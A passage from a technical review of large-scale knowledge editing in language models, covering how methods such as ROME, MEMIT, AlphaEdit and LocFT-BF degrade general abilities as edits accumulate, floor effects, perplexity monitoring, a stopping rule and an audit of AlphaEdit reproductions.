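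Editing is also more likely to ruin long answers than short ones. Suppose it adds a 0.1% chance per token of an error that ruins the answer. A one-token answer then fails 0.1% of the time, but a 200-token solution to a maths problem fails about 18% of the time, since $1-0.999^{200}\approx0.18$.

### The studies that established the problem

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with facts from ZsRE, then tested them on eight tasks, including maths, dialogue, summarization and sentiment analysis, without worked examples in the prompt. Performance fluctuated but fell overall as ROME edits accumulated. A single edit with KN, which changes individual neurons linked to a fact, brought every task score close to zero. Larger batches of MEND and MEMIT edits usually did more damage too, even though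 each batch was applied as a single update.

They also measured how far ROME moved the edited weights in GPT-2 XL. The total absolute change after 15 edits was about seven times the change after one. The expected growth is about fourfold if the updates are independent and fifteenfold if they all point the same way.

Yang, Sun and colleagues found that even one ROME edit could ruin a model. Using CounterFact, they edited a fresh copy each time and counted 77 edits that caused collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. This is well under 1% of the dataset, so an average over all edits would hardly have changed. (These were the collapses that *Rebuilding ROME* later traced to inconsistent keys in the code.)

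Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, asked how many edits a model can take. They applied CounterFact edits one at a time and tested the models with several worked examples in each prompt. For Llama-2-7B, the results included:

| Method | Edits | MMLU | GSM8K (school maths) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 45.9% | 14.4% | 59.2% |
| ROME | 20 | 44.2% | 14.9% | 56.3% |
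| ROME | 50 | 27.0% | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| ROME | 100 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 50 | 45.7% | 15.1% | 59.1% |
| MEMIT | 100 | 44.3% | 9.9% | 53.7% |
| MEMIT | 500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PMET | 1,000 | 45.7% | 13.2% | 58.2% |

"Should We Really Edit Language Models?" concludes that most editing methods preserve general ability for only a few dozen edits. After 10,000 edits, the models tested responded to every prompt with either nothing or random characters, which the paper calls the muting effect.

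The limit for a given method varies across models and studies. PMET did almost no damage to Llama-2-7B in 1,000 edits, but it reduced Mistral-7B's scores to zero on all four main tasks within 20. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, Li, Liu and colleagues found MMLU scores nearly intact after 100 edits, while Ma and colleagues found scores on their tasks close to zero after 100 ZsRE edits. These two studies used different facts, tasks and prompts.

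Two other results from Li, Liu and colleagues need caution. Scores with GRACE fell to zero on every task by 100 edits, even though the method leaves the original weights unchanged. Yang, Sun and colleagues later measured almost perfect locality for GRACE after 1,000 edits, so the zeros suggest a problem with the settings or the code. MEND appeared harmless after 1,000 edits, although Gupta and colleagues had seen it destroy models within 100. In their text, Li, Liu and colleagues also list MEND among the methods that cause significant degradation, which contradicts their published scores. They did not report edit success alongside ability, so readers can't check whether the MEND edits took effect.

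Ma and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why damage accelerates. They tracked the largest singular value of the summed update, which is the most the update can stretch any input vector. For MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, it was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. Their method, PRUNE, shrinks singular values that exceed the largest one in the original matrix. After 100 ZsRE edits, MEMIT with PRUNE stayed close to the unedited model on the ability tasks, but PRUNE kept MEND usable for only about 20 edits.

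### Floor effects

A task can reveal damage only if the unedited model does better than guessing. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL, which scored 21.0% on MMLU and 19.4% on CommonsenseQA before editing, while guessing gives 25% and 20%. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the scores were 21.0% and 19.9%. These stable scores are not evidence that the edits were harmless, because the model showed no measurable skill on either test before editing.

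The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Ma and colleagues report that larger models declined more, because 300 MEMIT edits left GPT-2 XL's scores largely unchanged and reduced those of two Llama models almost to zero. GPT-2 XL's scores may have fallen less because they were lower before editing. Li, Liu and colleagues report the opposite for ROME on the Pythia family, where larger models declined more slowly.

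To compare tasks with different floors, calculate the share of above-floor ability that the edited model keeps. If $a_0$ is the score before editing, $a_n$ the score after $n$ edits and $f$ the floor, the share is

$$\frac{a_n-f}{a_0-f}.$$

Yang, Sun and colleagues used MEMIT to make 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, one after another. The last column shows the formula applied to their scores.

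| Task | Unedited | Edited | Floor | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 78.5% | 70.7% | 50% | 73% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 57.1% | 47.5% | 25% | 70% |
| MMLU, four subjects | 36.9% | 28.3% | 25% | 28% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a last word) | 68.1% | 49.2% | 0% | 72% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading a passage) | 20.4% | 6.9% | 0% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 18.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 6% |

The paper describes MEMIT as preserving the model's capabilities in this run, but the model had lost almost all its ability to answer Natural Questions. A tester who used only PIQA and HellaSwag might have missed this loss. The results also count against the claim by Li, Liu and colleagues that editing affects different abilities about equally. In their own data, 100 MEMIT edits lowered Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score by about 31% but its above-chance MMLU score by only 8%.

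The lowest score a broken model can get, its floor, depends on how the tester reads the answer. If the tester compares the probabilities of the four options, a broken model will still score about 25% on MMLU. If the model must write the answer, it can score zero, as in the experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues. A simple way to find the floor is to run the whole test on a deliberately broken copy of the model.

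A damaged model can even do better on some tests. Li, Liu and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and ToxiGen, which tests the recognition of toxic text, often improved after 100 edits. They suspect that the disruption itself caused the improvement. Very easy tasks can also hide damage, because a model may lose a good deal of skill before it starts to fail them.

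### Perplexity as a cheap alarm

Running several benchmarks after every edit takes too long, so Yang, Sun and colleagues proposed perplexity as a substitute. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 37 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as it would be with 37 equally likely options. Perplexity is measured on ordinary text, so teacher forcing here doesn't leak the answer to any edit.

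The researchers assembled 10,000 sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, with subsets of 1,000 and 50 for faster checks. They used editing to produce 23 versions of each of three models, with perplexities ranging from normal to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity tended to score lower on tasks. This is strong evidence that perplexity can detect collapse, but much weaker evidence that it can detect mild damage, because such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

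The researchers counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity passed 1,000, which is far too high a threshold for protecting skills. Unedited Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 37.3, and the MEMIT-edited model in the table above had reached only 99.8 when it had lost 94% of its Natural Questions score. After 107 ordinary ROME edits, perplexity was 37.5, although the Natural Questions score had fallen from 18.6% to 17.3%. The researchers intended perplexity as a monitor for drastic changes. A rise should prompt a full test and can't substitute for one.

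### Questions, prompts and checkpoints

With 1,319 questions, the size of GSM8K's test set, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A tester can measure changes more precisely by using the same questions before and after editing and counting only the answers that changed. If $b$ answers went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, out of $n$, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is roughly

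$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers became wrong after editing and 40 became right. Accuracy fell by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. Treating the runs before and after editing as unrelated samples would give a standard error of about 2.2 points for accuracy near 50%.

The prompts should stay fixed throughout the run. Worked examples in the prompt help a model that still has a skill but has lost the expected answer format, while an instruction without examples is closer to ordinary use. Reporting scores for both kinds of prompt would separate loss of skill from loss of format. The tester should also save the full outputs and count how many contain no readable answer.

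Fluent text is not enough to show that an edited model has kept its general abilities. Li, Liu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a word problem about a program with 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second and 30% fewer in its third. The unedited model correctly gave a total of 366. After 50 ROME edits, the model wrote a readable explanation but gave 9 as its final answer.

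Testers can run ability tests at the same checkpoints where they score the edits. If ability collapses between two checkpoints, they can return to the last good saved model, replay half of the edits in between and test again. When the collapse occurs between 100 and 500 edits, six rounds of halving will usually locate it to within about seven edits.

### The 3,000-edit benchmark

The limit of a few dozen edits no longer holds for newer methods. Yang, Tang and colleagues compared LocFT-BF with six other methods on three models, using 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. They scored the edits with free generation and added an end-of-text marker to every method's training answers so that models could learn to stop. They measured general ability as the average score on MMLU, Natural Questions, GSM8K, film-review sentiment and German-to-English translation.

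For CounterFact on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the results included:

| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 71.9% | 48.5% | 19.3% |
| RECT | 0.5% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 94.3% | 39.9% | 54.1% |
| RLEdit | 65.3% | 33.2% | 55.5% |
| UltraEdit | 68.3% | 31.2% | 56.9% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.7% | 33.2% | 57.1% |

The model edited with MEMIT still gave the right answer for nearly 72% of the edits, even in free generation, so edit success alone would not have shown that it had lost most of its general ability. The most damaged models in the benchmark levelled off at an average of about 15% across the five tasks, which is what guessing on MMLU (25%) and sentiment (50%) would give, with zeros on the other three. Measured from that floor, the MEMIT-edited model kept only about a tenth of its original ability.

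Good results after a few edits may not hold after many, as RECT shows. Gu, Xu and colleagues introduced RECT to repair the damage they had found. It discards the parts of an update that change the weights least in relative terms. In their tests it preserved over 94% of editing performance, but they left larger numbers of edits to future work. After 3,000 edits, almost nothing remained of either the edits or the model's abilities.

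Results on one model can also mislead. AlphaEdit did well on Llama, but on the same dataset its edit success was 6.7% on Mistral-7B and 32.2% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the edited models' average ability scores were 15.5% and 17.5%. LocFT-BF was much steadier, although Mistral's ability score fell from 44.8% to 41.5%.

The researchers who built the benchmark also developed LocFT-BF, and their choices favour it somewhat. They selected which part of each model to train by comparing many locations (160 for Llama) after 1,000 ZsRE edits. In that search, they measured ability with GSM8K, MMLU and translation, three of the five tasks in the final test. For the other methods, they tuned only the batch sizes and kept the official settings for everything else. However, LocFT-BF also worked with a default location on a different type of model, where success was 96.3% after 1,000 QAEdit edits and ability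 fell only from 47.1% to 45.6%. Jeong and colleagues, working on a rival method, also measured nearly perfect edit success for LocFT-BF on CounterFact.

LocFT-BF's weakest result is generalization. On CounterFact, it scored 33.2% with Llama, below MEMIT's 48.5%, and 11.8% with Qwen. Yang, Tang and colleagues attribute this to test prompts that put unrelated text before the question, which MEMIT and AlphaEdit already account for during editing. Training LocFT-BF with similar text raised generalization to 50.9% with Llama and 44.9% with Qwen, with almost no change in general ability.

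### From 20,000 edits to 2 million

Yang, Tang and colleagues next increased the number of ZsRE edits to 100,000 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. LocFT-BF kept almost all its edits and the models' general abilities, but generalization declined. General ability dropped sharply beyond 20,000 edits with RLEdit and UltraEdit, and their edit success was low throughout.

They also made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B with LocFT-BF. Edit success was 99.8% and generalization was 57.6%, while the average score on the five general-ability tasks fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. That 2.3-point drop could come from a drop of more than 11 points on one task if the other four stayed the same. The result shows that the model can hold 100,000 new facts, but not that early edits would survive if the edits were made one by one, because LocFT-BF revisits every edit during training.

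*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the stricter kind of sequence, in which each update adds one new fact and earlier facts are not revisited. HiEdit extends RLEdit with a second network that chooses which layers to change for each fact. After 8,000 ZsRE edits, Llama-3-8B matched 82.1% of answer tokens, up from 36.6% before editing. On CounterFact, edit success was 66.5% under the usual test, which requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, and 31.7% when the new answer's tokens had to be the model's top choice.

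The researchers also tested ability during a run of 20,000 ZsRE edits, using F1 scores on six tasks. With earlier methods, most scores fell sharply after 5,000 edits. With HiEdit, most were comparable to the unedited model's after 10,000 and remained fairly strong at 20,000. This is good evidence that one-by-one editing no longer has to destroy a model within a few hundred edits, though the weaker CounterFact scores suggest many of the edits would fail in free generation.

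*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest claim, reporting high accuracy with up to 2 million edits. For each batch, the method takes a hidden state and a gradient for every fact, rescales them using running averages from earlier batches, and solves for the weight change in one step. The paper defines edit success as producing the desired output for the edit prompt, which fits both teacher forcing and free generation.

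In the free-generation benchmark by Yang, Tang and colleagues, UltraEdit's success rate on Llama after 3,000 edits was 34.9% on ZsRE, 68.3% on CounterFact and 72.7% on WikiBigEdit, while the model's general ability hardly changed. Competitors ran this test, and better settings might have raised the scores. Still, these results make 2 million edits a poor measure of how many facts a user could retrieve from the model.

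WikiBigEdit is useful for long tests because its facts come from real changes to Wikidata, a public database. Thede, Roth and colleagues built it with more than 500,000 question-answer pairs for *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), where they compared editing with retrieval and continued fine-tuning. Papers on large-scale editing should include both alternatives, since an operator could use either instead of editing.

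Methods that retrieve stored edits need a separate test of general ability. LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), stores edits as text and sends a question to the unedited model unless a classifier finds a relevant edit. Its effect on general ability therefore depends on how often the classifier wrongly selects an edit for an ordinary task. A tester should count these errors as the store grows, especially on long prompts that mention many names.

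### A minimum set of tests and a stopping rule

A basic set for a long run would include:

- **Multi-step maths**, such as GSM8K, with the full solution written by the model.
- **Facts from memory**, such as Natural Questions, in free generation. Remove any question that an edit should change. QAEdit takes some of its edits from this dataset, so overlaps are likely.
- **A broad exam**, such as MMLU, with results by subject as well as the average.
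- **A task based on a supplied text**, such as translation or summarization.
- **Perplexity on ordinary text**, along with a few saved samples of the model's writing.

Testers should replace any task on which the unedited model scores near the floor or near perfect. If people will use the model, testers should also run safety tests and compare the results with the other scores, because an apparent improvement in safety may come from damage to the model.

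Before the run, the tester should set the largest acceptable loss for each task. A reasonable limit might be 10% of the unedited model's score above the floor. The run continues only if the measured loss plus two standard errors stays below that limit. For example, if a model starts at 60% on a task with a floor of zero, the limit is 6 points. With a standard error of 1 point, the run stops once the measured loss reaches 4 points. Asking fewer questions increases the standard error and stops the run earlier, so a tester can't get a better result that way.

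The tester can check perplexity after every update and run a full test at each planned checkpoint and whenever perplexity rises by 10%. The 10% threshold is a starting point and needs adjusting for each model. Running this many checks will produce some false alarms, so the tester should repeat a failed task with fresh questions before ending the run. If the model fails again, its reported capacity is the number of edits at the last checkpoint it passed.

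That number should be reported with edit success and retention, because an editor that changes nothing would never trigger the rule. When Yang, Sun and colleagues used MEMIT to apply the 107 facts that had caused collapses to GPT-2 XL, perplexity rose only from 68.4 to 72.9, but just 23 of the edits worked.

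## A worked audit: AlphaEdit from 2,000 to 10,000 edits

AlphaEdit is a good test case for these checks because it has near-perfect published scores after 2,000 edits and a mathematical guarantee that editing leaves other knowledge unchanged, and several other teams have since run it. Others who ran the code reproduced its published edit success and locality. The guarantee does not hold for the version people use, and beyond 2,000 edits the results depend heavily on the model and sometimes contradict each other.

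### What the projection guarantees

AlphaEdit uses the same kind of Wikipedia sample as MEMIT, with the sampled keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. In place of MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old outputs, it multiplies every update $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that $PK_0=0$. Then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0+\Delta(PK_0)=WK_0,$$

and the edited layer returns exactly its old output for every sampled key, however large $\Delta$ is.

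To find $P$, Fang and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvector is a direction in the space of keys, and its eigenvalue measures how heavily the sampled keys use that direction. AlphaEdit keeps only the unused directions, those with an eigenvalue of zero, which span the null space. If these are the columns of $\hat U$, then $P=\hat U\hat U^\top$.

Because the projection is linear, the guarantee also covers any linear combination of sampled keys. It also holds across several edited layers if every key in a prompt is covered, because the first edited layer then passes on the same internal states as before editing, and the next layer receives the same keys.

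A key with some component outside the sampled directions has no such protection, but an edit works only if its subject's key has such a component. If $Pk_1=0$, the update can't change that subject's output at all. AlphaEdit therefore needs the edited subject's key to have a component in directions that neither the sample nor any other subject worth preserving uses. This is hard to satisfy when the edited subject is an ordinary person or building, much like the ones to be preserved.

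The published scores already show that the guarantee doesn't cover CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. On Llama-3-8B, locality fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% after 2,000 edits, so the model's outputs for some of those prompts must have changed.

### Why the null space leaks

The sample usually has at least a small component in every direction. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ therefore usually has no zero eigenvalues, so its exact null space contains only the zero vector and an exact projection would block every edit. For this reason, Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, and *BetaEdit* uses a cutoff of 0.02.

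This cut-off limits the leak on the sampled keys without removing it. Let $D$ be the total projected update so far, $u_j$ and $\sigma_j$ the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and $\varepsilon$ the cut-off. The squared change in the outputs, summed over all sampled keys, is

$$\lVert DK_0\rVert_F^2=\sum_{\sigma_j<\varepsilon}\sigma_j\lVert Du_j\rVert^2\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\lVert D\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The leak is therefore at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the size of the update, which is 10% for a cut-off of 0.01 and 14% for 0.02. (If the code averages over keys instead of adding them up, the same bound applies to the typical shift per key.) As edits accumulate and $D$ grows, so does the room for leakage.

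Liu, Liu and Li measured this leak over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. It grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than the leak from MEMIT, which has no such guarantee. They plot the sizes but don't give numbers. Their measure uses the keys in $K_0$, so it doesn't cover leaks onto keys outside that sample, which could be larger.

Measurements of the model's output support the same conclusion. In their study of locality scoring, Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 joint edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared its output on CounterFact before and after. The KL divergence was 0.63 for AlphaEdit and 0.43 for MEMIT. A joint batch has no earlier edits to protect, so this result mainly compares AlphaEdit's projection with MEMIT's penalty. MEMIT's figure would change with a different $\lambda$.

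Liu, Liu and Li's BetaEdit puts MEMIT's penalty back inside the projection, adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set, and recomputes $P$ every 1,000 edits. They tested it with CounterFact edits made one at a time, and gave MEMIT and AlphaEdit a record of earlier edits too. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
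|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 300 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

On the Llama model, MEMIT's penalty was still needed alongside AlphaEdit's projection. Without the penalty, BetaEdit's success after 5,000 edits also fell to zero, and the model's MMLU score fell from 59.0% to 10.0%. On GPT-J, removing the penalty lowered success only from 96.6% to 95.9%. The leak seems to matter much less there, and nobody has explained why. GPT-J's MMLU score is uninformative here because it was close to chance throughout.

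Liu, Liu and Li also prove that keeping a record of earlier edits makes the accumulated update smaller, provided no two updates oppose each other. By the bound above, this also limits the leak, so the record should protect unedited knowledge as well as earlier edits. The benefit depends on the edits having fairly distinct keys. When they attached edits to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", even the version with a record had ruined all three test models by 2,000 edits.

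### Do the published scores hold up?

In June 2026, Suresh and Hariharan reran the official AlphaEdit code with the original setup of 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Their CounterFact results were:

| Model | Run | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Published | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 | 32.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rerun | 99.25 | 93.40 | 68.96 | 3.44 |
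| GPT-2 XL | Published | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 | 39.38 |
| GPT-2 XL | Rerun | 99.50 | 94.60 | 66.05 | 2.57 |
| GPT-J | Published | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 | 42.08 |
| GPT-J | Rerun | 99.80 | 96.05 | 75.70 | 15.44 |

The first three scores are within about a point of the published ones, but the consistency score differs greatly. Consistency measures how closely the model's text about the edited subject resembles a Wikipedia text about the new answer. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the low scores to the edited models' incoherent text.

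But most of the gap was there before any editing. In the rerun, the unedited Llama model scored 3.55 for consistency, compared with 24.14 in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan suspect a text-generation function in the code that sets its starting context by the shortest prompt in a batch. When they switched to a standard function and ran the prompts one by one, the unedited models' consistency moved closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Editing may therefore do some damage that the other scores don't reflect, though Suresh and Hariharan couldn't separate this from faults in the code.

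A general collapse at this point seems unlikely, because AlphaEdit scored 94.3% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the free-generation test by Yang, Tang and colleagues. But the answers in that test were short, and consistency depends on longer passages.

The locality score on ZsRE also reproduced (32.9%, against a published 32.6%), but it is weak evidence of preservation. Fang and colleagues define it as the share of predictions that stay the same after editing. The unedited model would score 100% under that definition, but they report 31.9%, so the score must instead measure agreement with reference answers. Such a score can stay almost the same even when many predictions change.

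The published lead over MEMIT is less secure than AlphaEdit's own scores. Fang and colleagues report 65.7% edit success for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, 33 points below AlphaEdit. But when Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT a record of earlier edits in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, it got 99.6% on the same kind of score, and AlphaEdit got 99.4%. Most of the original lead in edit success therefore probably came from the record of earlier edits and not from the projection. The formula that Fang and colleagues print for MEMIT does include such a record, which is hard to square with the 65.7%. (Two of the BetaEdit researchers also worked on this study, so the two aren't independent.)

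### Adding success and locality

Edit success and locality on CounterFact both compare the probabilities of the new and original answers. Edit success counts how often the new answer is more probable, while locality counts how often the original is, so their sum is informative. The check below is this report's own calculation from the published scores.

Suppose a model prefers the new answer on a share $a$ of the edit prompts and a share $b$ of the neighbourhood prompts. Edit success is $a$ and locality is $1-b$, so

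$$\text{success}+\text{locality}=1+(a-b).$$

If the model treats both kinds of prompt alike, $a=b$ and the sum is 100%, whatever the model prefers. Anything above 100% shows how much more often it prefers the new answer where it should. (Medical statisticians use the same quantity, called Youden's index, to judge diagnostic tests.) The scores that Suresh and Hariharan report for Llama-3-8B give:

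| Edits | Edit success | Locality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 97.3% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 168.2% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 122.2% |

At 2,000 edits, the model clearly distinguishes edited subjects from their neighbours. At 5,000 edits, the sum of the two scores is almost the same as before editing. But the unedited model nearly always prefers the original answer, as it should, while the edited model has no preference on either kind of prompt, so the sum has to be read together with the individual scores.

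At 10,000 edits, the model prefers the new answer on 69% of edit prompts but also on 47% of neighbourhood prompts. If it also prefers the new answer on 47% of the prompts whose edits were lost, only about 42% of the edits survive, since $0.42+0.58\times0.47\approx0.69$.

The check is also useful for the rival methods in the original AlphaEdit paper. For MEND on GPT-2 XL, Fang and colleagues report 50.8% edit success and 49.2% locality, which sum to exactly 100%. MEND's scores on ZsRE were all zero. MEMIT has 65.7% edit success on Llama-3-8B, but its edit success and locality sum to 117%, so far fewer than two-thirds of its edits can have survived.

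The check works only for pairwise scores. When an answer counts only if it is the model's top choice, a broken model scores close to zero on both tests, so the sum is close to zero too.

### Results on newer models

Suresh and Hariharan also made 2,000 edits to five models that the original paper had not covered. The sums come from their CounterFact scores.

| Model | Success before | Success after | Sum before | Sum after | ZsRE success after |
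|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3% | 91.7% | 100.4% | 151.7% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 163.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 179.8% | 96.8% |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 46.4% | 48.9% | 100.8% | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8% | 45.3% | 98.9% | 100.5% | 0.4% |

AlphaEdit appears to fail on the last two models, but probably for different reasons. On this test, Phi-3 had almost no preference between the two answers even before editing. After "The capital of France is", it gave Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017, although the unedited model wrote fluent and factually sensible text. A competent model should pass this test easily, so something is wrong with either the test or the prompt format. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's merged weight matrices cause AlphaEdit to edit the wrong part of the network. They may be right,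 but these CounterFact scores aren't evidence for it, because there was almost no initial preference for the edits to change.

Gemma-2's unedited scores were normal once Suresh and Hariharan fixed a bug that made the tokenizer add a start marker to every answer. After editing, the model could no longer tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A plausible but untested explanation is that Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward module before adding it to the model's internal state, while AlphaEdit's formula assumes it does not. Making single edits to fresh copies of Gemma-2 would show whether AlphaEdit can edit the model at all, or whether the damage builds up over the 2,000 edits.

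### The strange results at 5,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan continued the CounterFact runs on four models. At 5,000 edits, all four had an edit success of 48% or 49%. By 10,000 edits, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B had stayed at that level, Llama-3-8B had partly recovered, and GPT-J had risen from 48.3% to 97.8%.

GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. The paper's standard errors are consistent with testing all 5,000 edits at the first checkpoint and all 10,000 at the second. For the average over 10,000 edits to be 97.8%, at least 95.6% of the first 5,000 must have passed. So edits that looked no better than chance at 5,000 would have recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits to the same weights.

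GPT-J's other scores did not collapse at 5,000 edits. Its F1 score for judging film reviews rose from 0.75 before editing to 0.77, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, rose from 0.57 to 0.68. In the BetaEdit experiments, which used a stricter test, AlphaEdit still had a 95.9% success rate on GPT-J after 5,000 edits.

Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that the recovery may come from an evaluation fault. Testing the wrong list of facts would not fully explain it, because the model would then have kept its normal preference for the original answers, which it did not. The model's text was also much more repetitive at 5,000 edits. They may have scored damaged or wrongly loaded weights and run the ability tests on different ones. Rescoring the saved 5,000-edit model, and reporting the first 5,000 edits separately at the 10,000 checkpoint, would probably show whether the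 recovery is real.

Until someone does this, I wouldn't use the 5,000-edit row as evidence of a limit, even for Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit also scored zero there in the BetaEdit tests, but with edits made one at a time instead of in batches of 100.

### Task scores up to 10,000 edits

The ability tests are better evidence that AlphaEdit has a limit. Suresh and Hariharan ran nine tests after every 1,000 edits, and the table shows F1 scores on four. XSTest mixes unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

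| Model | Edits | Film reviews | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
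| GPT-J | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Fang and colleagues reported that Llama-3-8B kept its general abilities through 3,000 edits, and the rerun largely reproduced this result. The steepest losses came between 5,000 and 6,000 edits. This is a single run, so the breaking point could be quite different with another sample of facts.

After 2,000 edits, Llama-3.2-3B had an edit success of 97.5% and a sum of 164%. Suresh and Hariharan count the Llama 3.2 models among AlphaEdit's best results on newer models, but by then the 3B model had lost nearly all of its MMLU and BoolQ scores. Most of the MMLU loss had occurred by 1,000 edits, when the score was 0.16.

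The XSTest scores are easy to misread. On a balanced test with two labels, a model that always gives the same label gets an F1 score of 0 for one label and 0.67 for the other, which averages to 0.33. Judging by its scores, Llama-3-8B was probably treating every request alike from 6,000 edits on. The score would be the same whether it refused everything or answered everything, but only the second would be dangerous. All four models settle at a similar score, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that refusal behaviour may therefore be less sensitive to editing. A simpler explanation is that 0.33 is the floor and three of the models started close to it, with scores of 0.39 to 0.42.

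BoolQ also has two labels, but the Llama models' scores fell to 0.07 or 0.08, lower than they would get by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". Most of their outputs were probably not readable answers.

### Two very different results for Qwen2.5-7B

Two studies used AlphaEdit to make ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues report 82.4% edit success, and Yang, Tang and colleagues report 2.7%. The studies differ in several ways:

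| | The 82.4% result | The 2.7% result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Batch size | 100 | Tuned for each method |
| Target answers | Apparently true, judging by the example given | Deliberately false |
| End-of-text marker in the target | Apparently not | Yes |
| Scoring | Every answer token must match | Free generation |
| General ability | Not tested | Fell from 58.5% to 16.3% |

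Free generation can't be the main reason for the gap. An average ability of 16.3% is close to the level of about 15% at which the most damaged models in that benchmark levelled off, and a model that damaged would fail an exact-match test too. The two experiments must have produced very different models.

The extra 1,000 edits may have been enough to break the model. False answers also require larger changes than true ones, which the model may already partly encode. The end-of-text marker could also matter, because it makes every edit push the model partly towards the same token, and shifts in the same direction add up fastest. None of these factors makes AlphaEdit fail on every model, since it reached 64.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same benchmark and left its general ability almost intact. Qwen could still be edited in this setup, since MEMIT reached 39.6% on it and left it with an average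 ability of 47.9%.

The easiest way to investigate would be to take the model that produced the 82.4% result, if anyone has saved it, and test it on free generation and MMLU. If it passes both, the tester can continue the same run to 3,000 edits, saving and testing the model every 500. A sudden drop in scores would suggest that the number of edits is the cause. If the model still works at 3,000 edits, the tester can repeat the run with false targets, then with the end-of-text marker, then with the other batch size, changing one thing at a time. Each version needs several samples of facts.
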